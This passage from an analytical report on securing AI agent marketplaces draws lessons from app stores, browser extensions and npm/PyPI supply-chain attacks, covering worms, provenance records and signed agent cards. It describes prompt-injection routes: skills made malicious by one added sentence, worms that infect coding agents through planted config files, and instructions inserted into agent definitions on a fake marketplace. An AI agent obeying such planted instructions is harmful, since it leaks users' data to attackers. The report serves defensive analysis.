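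$$\text{blocked} = dA, \qquad \text{missed} = (1-d)A$$

The operators publish only the number of apps they block. Google blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025. According to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*, Google attributes the fall to its defences deterring bad developers from trying. That may be right, but the number could also have fallen because Google missed more bad apps. Suppose developers submitted 2.5 million bad apps in 2024, so that 140,000 got through. With 1.75 million blocked in 2025, 100,000 got through if submissions fell to 1.85 million, or 750,000 if submissions stayed at 2.5 million.

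The number of banned accounts is equally ambiguous. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* reports that Google banned 333,000 developer accounts in 2023 and 158,000 in 2024. An operator can present a rising total as better detection and a falling one as better deterrence, so neither would count against the operator. The totals also mix serious fraud with minor rule violations, and one person may open many accounts.

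Apple's 59,000 removals are more informative because those apps had passed review. Apple describes puzzle games and calculators that developers altered after approval to commit financial fraud. Bait-and-switch updates are therefore common even in a store that reviews both new apps and updates. Apple does not report how long the apps were available or how much money users lost.

### Voice apps that ran on the developer's server

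A remote agent's code does not pass through the store, so the operator cannot examine it there as it can a phone app's. The closest precedent for a remote agent is an app for a voice assistant. Amazon calls these apps "skills" and Google called them "actions," but "voice apps" is clearer here because "skills" can also mean packages of instructions for an AI agent.

When someone tells Alexa to open a trip planner, Amazon turns the speech into text and matches it to a request the developer declared in advance. Amazon then sends a structured message to the developer's program, and Alexa reads out the reply. Amazon tests a voice app before listing it, but at the time of the main studies the developer could then change the program without a new test, much as the provider of a remote hotel agent can.

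In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested this review by submitting voice apps that each broke one of 55 content or privacy rules. Some apps contained advertisements or hate speech. Others collected personal data, such as a travel app that asked for a passport number to check whether the user needed a visa. Once an app had passed, the researchers removed the offending content and deleted any data the app had collected.

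| Platform and category | Submitted | Eventually approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, children's | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google Assistant, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google Assistant, children's | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon approved 193 of the 234 Alexa apps on the first attempt. To get the other 41 through, the researchers added a counter that delayed the forbidden response, for example until after the fifth session. This worked because Amazon's reviewers normally tried fewer than three voice responses.

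The reviewers were also inconsistent. They twice rejected an app about art that contained hate speech, giving a different reason each time, and then approved it with the same content. Cheng and colleagues once submitted 20 rule-breaking apps from one account within ten minutes, and Amazon approved all of them that day.

The 100% figure shows how loosely Amazon enforced its rules in 2019 and 2020, but not how many harmful apps other developers had listed. The researchers looked for those by testing 755 children's Alexa apps that had either a privacy policy or a low rating. They found 31 that broke the rules, mostly by advertising or asking for personal details. Amazon told them it had since added further checks.

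Amazon limited what an Alexa developer could steal after approval by passing on only speech that matched a type of answer the developer had declared, called a slot. An app that had declared only city names could not simply start collecting passwords. Cheng and colleagues got around this by declaring a slot that accepted first names, surnames and street names. Their children's app asked only for a first name during review, then for more personal details afterwards. Google's platform made the same attack easier because it had a general-purpose type that accepted any answer. The researchers reported the problem and later noticed that this type had disappeared.

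In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021) made a similar change to a trip planner. After Amazon approved it, they altered it to ask for the user's phone number, supposedly to text the itinerary. They also published apps under the names of Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings, although a reviewer stopped them from using Philips.

The same team collected listings for 90,194 voice apps from stores in seven countries. Alexa required an app to get permission before it could take a phone number from the user's account, but any app could avoid this by asking for the number aloud. In the US store, the researchers found 169 working apps that asked for protected data without the matching permission, nearly all of them by voice. Most were probably harmless, but about 60% had no privacy policy.

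Researchers had also warned that criminals could register names that sounded like those of popular apps. Lentzsch and colleagues found 85 pairs of confusable names but no systematic malicious abuse. Amazon may have acted on the warnings, or criminals may have had easier ways to make money. The lack of known attacks through remote agents could have similar explanations.

The two teams disagree about whether fake reviews would help an attacker. Cheng and colleagues found that when several apps shared a name, Alexa opened the one with the most reviews. Lentzsch and colleagues saw the same pattern in public data, then tested it by having twelve volunteers rate the less favoured of two apps with identical names. Alexa kept opening the other one. The apps Alexa favoured may have had more reviews because Alexa kept opening them.

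Seymour and colleagues argue that the design of these platforms makes meaningful approval nearly impossible. Reviewers can check a voice app only by talking to it, and the operator usually cannot tell when an app's program has changed. They recommend that operators host the programs and test every new version. Hosting alone would not be enough, because 203 of the 234 Alexa apps that Cheng and colleagues submitted used Amazon's hosting option and still passed review.

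### Browser extensions that lasted for years

Browser extensions are more like installed components. They run on the user's computer, often with access to the pages the user visits, and Google reviews them before listing them in the Chrome Web Store.

Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, studied 10,426 extensions that Google had removed as malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, 380 days passed between an extension's last update and its removal. One, TeleApp, lasted eight and a half years. The researchers consider the average a lower bound on how long the extensions were harmful, because earlier versions may also have been malicious. But it could overstate that time for extensions that relied on an outside server, which may have turned malicious long after the last update. The average also leaves out malware that Google never found.

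Together, these extensions had 280 million installs, counting each person once for every extension they installed. Their users rarely noticed a problem. About half the malicious extensions had no ratings, and the median score of the rest was 4.997 out of 5, almost the same as for harmless extensions.

Google could have caught some rule-breaking extensions by comparing new submissions with old ones. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez, 2024) reports that 86% of extensions that broke the Chrome Web Store's rules were extremely similar to items Google had already vetted. Hsu and colleagues give the example of nine screenshot extensions with identical background code. Google removed three of them for breaking its rules, but on three separate dates over two months.

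A developer can also sell an extension to someone who makes it malicious. The Great Suspender, which paused unused browser tabs, had about two million users when its developer sold it to an anonymous buyer in June 2020. A later version ran code from an outside server, and Google disabled the extension as malware in February 2021. Stores could watch for signs of such sales, such as a change in the developer's name. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026), in *Two Heads are Better Than One*, found that the developer's name changes more often on malicious extensions than on others. But a buyer who takes over the whole account can avoid this signal by keeping the old name.

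Other attackers take over extensions without the owner's consent. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) cites a news report on attackers who hijacked 35 Chrome extensions in 2024. They sent developers fake Chrome Web Store warnings with a link to a page where the developer could authorise an outside app. Authorising it let the attackers publish updates to the developer's extension. An employee of the security company Cyberhaven authorised the app on 24 December 2024. The attackers' version of Cyberhaven's extension passed Google's review and stayed available for about a day.

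In July 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, an extension with more than 1.6 million downloads. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) reports that one version contained hidden code for collecting the addresses of sites its users visited. The code was off by default, so a reviewer who only ran the extension might have seen no theft. In August, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) described extensions that stole cryptocurrency and login details.

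The latest major case is much larger, with 13.4 million installs. In October, *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that a group of related extensions sent users' searches through servers the operators controlled, apparently to earn money from the traffic. Google's review had therefore failed to keep out hundreds of these extensions or remove them promptly.

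### What carries over to agents

Permissions and isolation probably did more than review to limit the damage from bad phone apps, because they do not depend on anyone recognising an attack. For example, Hsu and colleagues found a Chrome extension called G-Eye that had the same code as a malicious one but had not requested two permissions that the harmful part needed, so that part could not run.

The same approach works for the code in an installed component. For example, a company can run a hotel-booking MCP server in a sealed environment with no access to the mailbox. The approach works less well for written instructions, such as a hotel skill, because the travel assistant makes every request itself, with its own permissions. A phone's operating system can identify which app is requesting the user's contacts, but it cannot determine whether the user, the skill or a web page prompted the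 assistant's request.

It is also hard to write narrow permissions for language. Suppose the skill needs to find a booking confirmation in the employee's mailbox. A permission to read email is easy to enforce, but it also covers letters from her doctor. A permission to read only hotel confirmations would fit better, but a program has to identify them, and if that program is a language model, it may misclassify a cleverly worded email. A permission to write to the hotel is also too broad, because it does not limit what the message contains.

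Chrome's rules on outside code are similarly hard to copy. The latest extension format requires developers to include all of an extension's resources in the package they submit, which gives reviewers more to inspect. This works because a browser can treat code differently from text. An agent can obey text on any page it reads, as AIR showed with its altered documentation page, so an equivalent rule would have to stop the agent from reading any outside pages.

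For remote agents, Alexa's slots are a more promising model. If the assistant could send a hotel agent only a city, two dates and a number of guests, a provider that turned malicious could not obtain a passport number by asking for it. A2A permits such structured data but also free text and files, so it is more like the option that disappeared from Google's platform. With fixed fields, however, the assistant could not pass on a request for a ground-floor room unless somebody had created a field for it.

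### The case for curated stores

A store operator can see patterns that someone looking at a single listing can't. Hsu and colleagues found 30 developers who had each published more than 100 malicious extensions, including one who had published 1,041. The ClawHub attackers likewise published hundreds of skills from a few accounts. An operator that closes such an account and checks all similar listings can remove a whole campaign at once.

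Stricter review also seems to work better. Google Assistant rejected far more of Cheng and colleagues' voice apps than Alexa did, and was strictest with children's apps. *SkillScanner* (2023) provides some evidence in Alexa's favour. It detected 14 voice apps with a missing privacy policy or an invalid name, problems their developers had fixed in the published versions. But such faults are much easier to spot than a hidden trigger.

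Many users assume that stores check their listings. In Cheng and colleagues' survey of 203 people, 71% of Alexa users and 90% of Google Assistant users definitely or probably trusted the company to detect inappropriate content. More than 90% of each group wanted the checks to happen before publication. A store that looks curated but barely checks its listings may therefore be worse than an openly unvetted one, because it encourages people to be less careful.

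It is hard to establish how much safer a curated store is than the open web. Google reports that its phone scanner identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025, but it does not give a comparable count for apps inside the store or say how many people installed those apps from outside it.

### The objections

Reviewing every submission takes a lot of labor. Apple's 9.1 million submissions come to about 25,000 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them by hand would take about 1.5 million hours a year, the work of more than 800 full-time reviewers. Apple uses machine learning to reduce this work, but a registry run by a few maintainers cannot do even a small fraction of it. Strict review may also reduce the number of apps available. In July 2020, Google Assistant had 114 children's voice apps and Alexa had 3,401. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Google's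 stricter review may explain the difference, although Google also limited each developer account to 12 projects.

Review also takes time. According to *SkillScanner*, developers of Alexa apps waited several days for feedback. Seymour and colleagues accept that testing every new version would slow development further. As when a company delays its own updates, the wait is most dangerous if the new version fixes a security flaw. The choice is harder for remote agents, because their providers may change them many times a day. Requiring review of every change would drive away many honest providers, but without that requirement the version an operator approves might already have been replaced.

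The most serious objection is that whoever controls the store decides which businesses can reach its users, and may compete with some of them. A company that runs both an agent marketplace and its own travel agent would have a reason to reject a rival, and could cite security as the explanation. Outsiders would find this hard to check. Chaudhry and colleagues found no published reason for 72% of the extensions that disappeared from the Chrome Web Store, so they could not tell whether Google or the developer had removed them.

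Safety measures can also extend an operator's control beyond its own store. Apple reports that in one month it prevented 2.9 million attempts to install or launch apps from outside the App Store and approved alternative marketplaces. Some of these apps were surely dangerous, but the block also enforces Apple's control over distribution. Google is extending identity checks to developers who distribute Android apps outside Google Play. Students and hobbyists can avoid the full checks only if they limit their apps to a small number of devices.

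Competing stores would weaken any one gatekeeper, and the MCP Registry allows for them by letting other organisations build stricter registries beneath it. But a malicious entry that one operator removes can survive in another store. Chaudhry and colleagues found 11 malicious extensions still available for Microsoft's Edge an average of 551 days after Google had removed the Chrome versions as malware. Some had received updates in the meantime. When the researchers reported seven that were still malicious and available in December 2025, Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day. It could have acted much sooner if it had routinely checked its own catalogue against Google's removals.

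## What package registries learned

Package registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python, let people publish first and deal with most harmful packages after somebody finds them. Many MCP servers reach their users through these registries, as postmark-mcp did, so the registries' record applies directly to them. Nearly all the evidence comes from real attacks on ordinary software, and none of it concerns remote agents.

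### Open publishing and automatic installation

Suppose a programmer at the travel company needs a package that formats dates. She types one command, and her package manager downloads that package, every package it depends on, and everything those depend on. This can add up to hundreds of packages, written by people she has never heard of. An npm package can also contain an install script, which traditionally ran on her computer, with her access, before she had used the package.

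Attackers can hide malicious code in these dependencies. A PyPI package called python3-dateutil contained no malicious code, but it depended on another package, jeilyfish, which fetched a script for stealing login keys. Jeilyfish had been on PyPI for a year when someone reported the pair in December 2019.

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt to measure the problem, found 469 malicious packages named in advisories and similar sources, and recovered the code of 174, published between 2015 and 2019. On average, 209 days passed between a package's publication and the first public report. The median was 67 days and the longest was 1,216. These times may be too high, because the study relied partly on archives and mirrors, which were more likely to have copied packages that stayed up longer. But the sample also leaves out packages that nobody caught.

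Of the 174 malicious packages that Ohm and colleagues studied, 61% had names that imitated other packages. They linked 157 of the 174 to at least one other in the set through shared code or dependencies, so a few campaigns probably produced most of the malware, as on ClawHub.

The scale is now much larger. GitHub, which runs npm, says that developers publish more than 30,000 packages there each day and that hundreds of them contain malicious code. Three hundred a day would be 1% of uploads, several times the share of malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found, although npm's figure counts new uploads and theirs counts skills that were still listed. GitHub scans every version, and a person confirms each detection before GitHub acts on it. Without that confirmation, a 1% false-positive rate would block about 300 legitimate packages a day, roughly one for every malicious package caught.

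*Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that npm now holds each release for five to 15 minutes while a scanner checks it. In September 2026, four releases containing a malicious file passed this check, even though security companies had described an identical file in detail in May. Quieter attacks can still last for years. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had published eight malicious packages since August 2023.

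### A new maintainer for event-stream

In 2018, a stranger asked to take over maintenance of the npm package event-stream, and its developer agreed. At the time, 1,600 other packages used event-stream, and people downloaded it about 1.5 million times a week. The new maintainer released a version that depended on flatmap-stream, a package that contained an encrypted payload.

The decryption key was the short description of the one package the attacker wanted to reach. The payload decrypted and ran only inside that package, where it checked how much money a cryptocurrency wallet held. Someone testing event-stream by itself could therefore have run it any number of times without seeing the attack.

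The attacker did not break into anything, so a check of the publisher's login or signature would have found nothing wrong.

### The Shai-Hulud worms

Shai-Hulud, named after the giant sandworms in *Dune*, is a family of malicious programs that spread from package to package without further help from the attacker. Microsoft describes how a version from August 2026 worked:

1. A programmer installs an infected package, and its install script starts the worm.
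2. The worm searches the computer for passwords and access tokens, including tokens for publishing on npm, and sends them to the attacker.
3. It lists every package that a stolen npm token can publish.
4. It downloads the latest version of each, adds itself and an install script, raises the version number and publishes the result.

Anyone who installs one of the new versions starts the cycle again. GitHub learned of the first worm on 14 September 2025 and removed more than 500 infected packages. A second wave in November infected almost 500 more packages and exposed over 26,000 GitHub repositories within a day, according to CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before*. The table shows the main waves of 2026, as Unit 42 and Microsoft describe them.

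| Date (2026) | First target | How the attacker got in | npm packages infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | SAP developer tools | Stolen credential | 4 |
| 11 May | TanStack, a set of web programming tools | Hijacked build system | 169 by the end of the day |
| 19 May | @antv, a set of charting tools | Maintainer's npm account | 323 in about an hour |
| 1 June | Red Hat cloud services | Employee's GitHub account | At least 32 |
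| 4 August | keyv, a data storage library ("ChainDrop") | Maintainer's GitHub account | More than 400 |

The August figure comes from Microsoft. The security company Aikido counted at least 868 packages, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*. Somebody published the worm's source code on 12 May, so later attacks may be the work of different people.

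Attacks also harmed some companies that had only installed a package. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reports that the TanStack attack hit it the same day. Investigators it hired from the security company Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

The worms have also begun to target AI agents. The April version stole configuration files for Claude and MCP. The August version used stolen GitHub credentials to add files to the Claude and Visual Studio Code settings in other projects. Using either tool in those projects could then restart the worm, so a coding agent could be infected through a project whose own npm packages were all clean.

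### Two-factor login

Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, so an attacker who steals only a maintainer's password cannot publish. In September 2025, GitHub promised in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* to require two-factor login whenever someone publishes from their own computer, and to replace six-digit codes with keys that follow the FIDO standard. An attacker can capture a code through a fake login page and use it immediately, but a FIDO key works only on the genuine site.

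Automated systems can't press a hardware key, so npm also issued access tokens that bypass the second factor. The worms targeted these tokens. GitHub's plan limited new publishing tokens to seven days, but that is still ample time for a worm that can infect 323 packages in an hour. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) reports that npm began phasing out the bypass tokens in July 2026. Four weeks later, the August worm was still checking whether stolen tokens could bypass two-factor login.

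An attacker may also get around the second factor by taking over the account's email address or using a recovery code. Since June 2026, changing the email address or using a recovery code has put a high-impact npm account into read-only mode for 72 hours, giving its owner time to object. This would not have prevented the event-stream attack, because the package's new maintainer could have used their own hardware key.

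### Verified build systems

Many projects publish through a build system, a service that turns source code into a finished package. The build system used to need a stored npm token, which a worm could steal. With trusted publishing, the maintainer specifies on npm which build process may publish the package. For each release, the build system proves its identity and receives a short-lived credential. PyPI introduced this in April 2023 and npm followed in July 2025, two months before the first worm.

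TanStack had adopted trusted publishing, and all its maintainers used two-factor login, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. The attacker stole none of their credentials and needed no maintainer's approval. Unit 42 reconstructed what happened:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated check ran the proposed code before anyone had accepted it.
2. That code placed poisoned files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release process also used. They sat there for eight hours.
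3. A maintainer made a genuine change, which started the release process. It loaded the poisoned files, and the attacker's code copied the publishing credential from the computer's memory.
4. Within six minutes, the attacker had published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

Trusted publishing replaced the long-lived token with a temporary one, but an attacker who controlled the build system could still use it. In the keyv attack, the intruder worked more directly, adding malicious files to the project through a maintainer's GitHub account and then making a release. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports a flaw in trusted publishing itself that exposed packages with 10 million combined downloads.

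npm's response, introduced in May 2026, is staged publishing. The build system can only submit a new version, and a maintainer has to approve it with a second factor before anyone can install it. This would probably have stopped the TanStack attack, since 84 unexpected versions waiting for approval are hard to miss. A single extra version from a busy project would be easier to approve by mistake. Staged publishing is also optional, and GitHub's July 2026 summary of its reforms gives no adoption figures.

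### Provenance records

A provenance record is a signed statement of where a package came from. If $P$ is the package and $H(P)$ its hash, the record is roughly

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}\big(H(P),\ \text{repository},\ \text{commit},\ \text{build process}\big)$$

Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature. This exposes an attacker who steals a token and uploads a package from their own computer, because the upload lacks a record from the project's usual build process. For example, attackers compromised the popular package Axios in March 2026, and the blog AutoDoc Security Notes points out that the malicious releases had no provenance, while genuine ones normally did. GitHub also treats a package that suddenly stops using trusted publishing as a warning sign.

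The 84 TanStack versions all had valid provenance records. According to Unit 42, this was the first documented case of a worm publishing packages with valid provenance at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a widely used build security standard. The records were accurate because TanStack's release process had built the packages, using files that the attacker had poisoned.

Attackers have since published malicious packages with valid provenance several times. The malicious Red Hat packages had it, as did the first packages in the keyv attack, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). In October, *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reported a worm that generated valid provenance records as it spread.

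A provenance record doesn't describe what a package does, but checking it is still worthwhile because it forces attackers to break into a build system or a source repository, which takes more work than using a stolen token. Many of the malicious versions in the August attack matched no change in the project's public source code, so a company that compared each release with the source could have rejected them.

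### Public transparency logs

A signature is less useful if somebody can issue it in secret. An intruder who controlled a signing service could produce a false record for one victim, then delete the evidence. Sigstore, the signing system behind npm's provenance records, therefore enters them in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. A simplified version of such a log gives each entry $e_n$ a fingerprint that also depends on all the entries before it:

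$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\ e_n)$$

Changing or removing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so anyone who saved one of those fingerprints can detect the alteration.

The log helps only if someone watches it, and even then it does not stop a bad release. A maintainer could set up an alert for unplanned releases, which would have caught the TanStack attack within minutes. TanStack had no internal alert and heard about the attack from outsiders, according to devtake's summary of TanStack's own review. An alert would not have helped with event-stream, because the attacker would have received it.

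### Lock files and install scripts

Developers usually accept a range of versions for each dependency so that they get fixes automatically. The @antv attacker exploited this by giving malicious releases higher version numbers than the genuine ones. One package jumped from 2.2.0 to 2.4.0, and any project that accepted all versions beginning with 2 would have downloaded the malicious release on its next fresh install.

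A lock file prevents this by pinning every package in a project, including the dependencies of dependencies, to an exact version and hash. The protection ends when someone updates the file, which a coding agent might do without being asked while fixing a broken build.

Lock files can also keep packages on outdated versions with security flaws. Ohm and colleagues cite a study by Decan and colleagues in which nearly half of the npm packages inherited security flaws from other packages, mainly because developers had pinned their dependencies to outdated versions.

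Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, blocks dependencies' install scripts unless the user approves them. This cuts off the worms' fastest route, because without an install script a malicious package can act only when a program uses it. In Ohm and colleagues' collection, 56% of the packages started their attack during installation. But RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, had no install scripts, and malicious packages there started their attack when a program ran them.

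The same shift is already visible on npm. On 14 July, six days after the release of version 12, Microsoft (2026) identified an attack on the AsyncAPI packages that delivered its payload when a program loaded the package. The August worm still relied on install scripts, yet it spread widely. Presumably many developers had not yet updated npm, though no source gives the share who had. Those who have updated can approve a script that a package needs, and an attacker who later takes over that package may be able to use that approval.

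### A waiting period for new versions

A package manager can also refuse any version that is too new. Two package managers and GitHub's update tool now offer this:

| Tool | Wait | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm 11, an alternative to npm's installer | 24 hours | Yes |
| Dependabot, which proposes updates to GitHub projects | Three days | Yes, except for security updates |
| npm, since February 2026 | Chosen by the user | No |

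The details for pnpm and npm come from the blog of Stephane Robert, who argues that a setting that is off by default might as well not exist for most projects. This slightly overstates the problem for companies with a security team, but is probably right for everyone else.

In Ohm and colleagues' collection, the median time to discovery was 67 days, so a three-day wait would have avoided fewer than half the attacks. Worms are much easier to notice. The TanStack packages stayed available for hours, so a 24-hour wait would probably have protected nearly everyone. Waiting works best against fast, conspicuous attacks and does little against an encrypted payload like event-stream's.

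Even if everyone waits to install new packages, malicious ones can be discovered without a victim raising the alarm, because security companies scan packages as they appear. A more serious concern is that attackers can prepare for those scanners. Unit 42 reports that current attacks often include dormant dependencies that become active only under particular conditions.

Dependabot skips its waiting period for a security update only if a security advisory has been published, so a publisher cannot avoid the wait just by calling a release urgent.

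### App stores, package registries and agent marketplaces

| | App stores | Package registries | Agent marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | Registered developers, whom the operator can ban | Almost anyone with an account | Often anyone with an account or web domain; corporate registries are stricter |
| What the operator checks | Apps and updates, with software and human reviewers | On npm, every version, with a scanner; people confirm detections | Installed components: anything from several scanners to nothing. Remote agents: little beyond the card |
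| Whether the thing checked is the thing that runs | Usually for phone apps, apart from content they load later; not for voice apps on a developer's server | Yes, if a lock file fixes every hash and the package downloads nothing more | Installed components: only if the user fixes the version and it follows no outside instructions. Remote agents: the customer normally cannot tell |
| What limits it at run time | Permissions and isolation | Usually only the user's own access rights | Installed components: often only the agent's access rights. Remote agents: they receive only what the orchestrator sends |
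| How the operator recalls it | Removes it from the store and can sometimes disable installed copies | Removes it from the registry and publishes a warning; installed copies remain | Removes the listing; installed copies remain, and a remote agent can keep running at the same address |

Recalling a package from a registry is hard because other software may depend on it. In 2016, the removal of a tiny npm package called left-pad disrupted thousands of projects, as Pautsch and colleagues recount. npm now restricts removals by publishers, so TanStack could not immediately withdraw the malicious versions, which other packages depended on.

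Most of the registries' reforms could work for skills and locally run MCP servers without much change. A marketplace could require two-factor login, sign each release, log it publicly, and let users pin a version and delay updates. But these measures mainly show who released an item, how they built it and whether it has changed since. They would have exposed few of the ClawHavoc skills, because the attackers published those from their own accounts.

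Judging what an item does is harder for a skill than for a package. The malicious file in one Red Hat package was more than 20 times as large as the file it replaced, which Unit 42 considers a reliable warning sign. An attacker can make a hotel skill malicious by adding one sentence, such as an instruction to use a "booking verification service". The skill's provenance record could correctly name the publisher, the repository and the commit that added the sentence, and the assistant would still send the itinerary to that service.

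## What identity, signatures and reputation can prove

A provenance record can name the right publisher and still accompany a harmful skill, so a company needs to know exactly what each kind of proof covers. A registry could support four separate claims about a hotel agent:

| Claim | Usual proof | An attack it blocks | An attack it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| This publisher controls this name | A login, or a test of control over a web domain | A stranger publishes under a hotel chain's own name | A stranger uses a similar name, or the real owner turns malicious |
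| Nobody has altered this file | A hash or signature | An intruder rewrites the agent card before the assistant reads it | The publisher wrote something harmful in the first place |
| A third party vouches for this ability | A certificate signed by an auditor | An agent advertises a skill that it lacks | The agent has other abilities that the auditor never tested |
| This agent has behaved well before | Ratings or transaction records | A known thief keeps trading under the same name | The thief returns under a new name, or buys fake ratings |

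The evidence on signatures and credentials consists mostly of designs, prototypes and laboratory attacks. The evidence on ratings comes from live registries of remote agents, which is unusual in this field, although most entries in those registries are not working agents.

### Checking a signed agent card

A2A lets a provider sign its agent card. The documentation of Bernstein, an open-source agent project, and a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation describe how a client checks the signature. For the travel assistant, the steps would be:

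1. The assistant downloads the hotel agent's card and sets the attached signatures aside.
2. It rewrites the rest of the card in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces. Two programs may write the same card with different spacing, which would otherwise make a genuine signature fail.
3. It reads the key identifier attached to the signature and looks up the matching public key, usually in a list at a web address.
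4. It tests the signature $\sigma$ with the public key $pk$ and the standard form of the card $C$:

$$\text{Verify}\big(pk,\ \text{standard}(C),\ \sigma\big) = \text{true}$$

5. It decides whether it trusts the owner of that key.

The test in step 4 fails if somebody changed the card's content after the provider signed it. Step 5 is harder to automate. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, says that the company needs its own policy on which signers to accept, where to get their keys, and what to do when a signer revokes a key.

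The reliability of a signature check depends most on where the client gets the key. Bernstein publishes its keys on the same website as the card, so an intruder who controlled the site could replace both, and the forged card would pass the check. AG2, a framework for building agents, describes a signature as binding the card to a key that the client already trusts. The travel company could meet that condition by storing the hotel provider's key when it first approves the agent.

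A signature stays attached to a card, so it also protects the card when a registry copies it or the assistant saves it. Ordinary web encryption protects the card only while it travels between two computers.

But according to the vendor's guide, signing cards is optional for providers, and clients should check any signature they find. An intruder could therefore delete the signature from an altered card, and an assistant that accepts unsigned cards would still accept the card. The company can prevent this by recording which providers sign their cards and refusing unsigned cards from them.

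A provider can still sign a manipulative card. For example, the owner of the Einstein agent could have signed its card, including the request that the agent be the top recommendation.

### Names and credentials

An assistant that meets a provider for the first time has no stored key for it, so it needs a trustworthy way to find one. The internet's domain name system (DNS) already links names to addresses, and there are several projects to extend it to agents. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, the Agent Name Service, as a universal agent directory based on DNS. Such a directory can help the assistant confirm that it has reached the holder of a name, but the holder may still be dishonest.

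AGNTCY's directory uses hash-based names for its records, which mainly protects against later edits. A company that saved a record's name on 1 March cannot receive a different record under that name in April. But every legitimate update also gets a new name, which the company has to obtain from a source it trusts.

NANDA's AgentFacts, the longer file that a NANDA index entry points to, focuses on third-party claims. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DNS*, designed it to carry credentials that outside organisations sign. For example, a payments auditor could sign a statement that the hotel agent handles card details properly. The assistant would check the auditor's signature, confirm that the auditor had not withdrawn the statement, and check that the auditor was on the travel company's list of accepted auditors. The company could also require two independent audits.

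*Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (Wang, Raskar and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding reputation scores and labels such as "kid-safe". The design also lets providers label themselves, and those labels deserve no more trust than an advertisement. An auditor's label is more trustworthy, but only if the auditor tested the agent carefully and the agent has not changed since.

Raskar and colleagues promise revocation in under a second and propose credentials that last less than five minutes. Sub-second revocation depends on the assistant checking the list of revoked credentials. An assistant that checked only expiry dates could accept a revoked credential for almost five minutes, long enough to send a passport scan.

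Zhang and colleagues' own design combines several of these ideas in three layers. A central root keeps a list of approved registries and can warn everyone if one turns malicious. The registries check and list agents. Search services called resolvers copy those listings and answer queries such as "hotel booking". A provider joins as follows:

1. It creates a pair of keys and sends the public one to a registry, with its web domain and a description of its agent.
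2. The registry tests whether the provider controls the domain.
3. The registry issues a longer name that ends in its own domain. In the paper's example, abc.com becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn.
4. The registry issues certificates, records the registration in a public log and publishes the agent's card.

The assistant then chooses how thoroughly to check an agent. At the basic level, it checks the agent's certificates and opens a connection in which both sides prove their identity. At the enhanced level, it also searches the public log, which would reveal a secret change to a registration. At the advanced level, it also compares the agent's key with a signed DNS record, so an intruder would need to falsify both.

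The prototype took 58 milliseconds on average to register an agent and 25 to find one. The tests measured speed and included no attacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly registered agent may still misuse tools or produce unsafe results, and they recommend monitoring its behaviour as well. The central root also raises the same objection as an app store, because whoever runs it decides which registries the resolvers search.

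### The Coral marketplace flaw

CoralOS, a server program that coordinates teams of agents, downloads descriptions and settings for new agents from Coral's marketplace. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026), an Ariel University study, reports that CoralOS accepted them without checking a signature or hash, a basic way to detect altered files. An attacker who controlled the marketplace's server, or diverted traffic meant for it, could therefore insert instructions into any agent's description, including an honest publisher's.

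Louck set up a fake marketplace in a laboratory, and CoralOS accepted its altered definitions in every test. Whether an agent then obeyed the inserted instructions depended on its language model. The flaw was in version 1.3.0 and remained in 1.4.0.

Fetch.AI's agent software had a similar weakness. Its agents have cryptographic identities, but they look up one another's web addresses in a central directory, and the software did not check that an address belonged to the agent it was looking for. Louck connected the genuine software to a false directory, which returned the address of a server he controlled. The software then sent that server a test message containing a payment credential.

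Payment details need the same protection. When CoralOS hired a remote agent, it got the cryptocurrency wallet address for payment from the provider's server and did not verify it. Louck's test server supplied an attacker's address, and CoralOS accepted it as the recipient. Signing the agent's definition would not have prevented this, because the server sent the wallet address separately.

To fix the marketplace flaw, Louck built a filter that requires the marketplace to sign every response, along with the time and a number used only once. The time and number stop an attacker from replaying an old response. The filter blocked the false marketplace and took about 0.2 milliseconds to check each signature. It would not help if an attacker stole the marketplace's signing key, so Louck suggests also requiring the publisher's signature or a public log. It also would not help against an attacker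 who listed a malicious agent in the normal way, because the marketplace would sign that entry too.

### What hardware attestation could add

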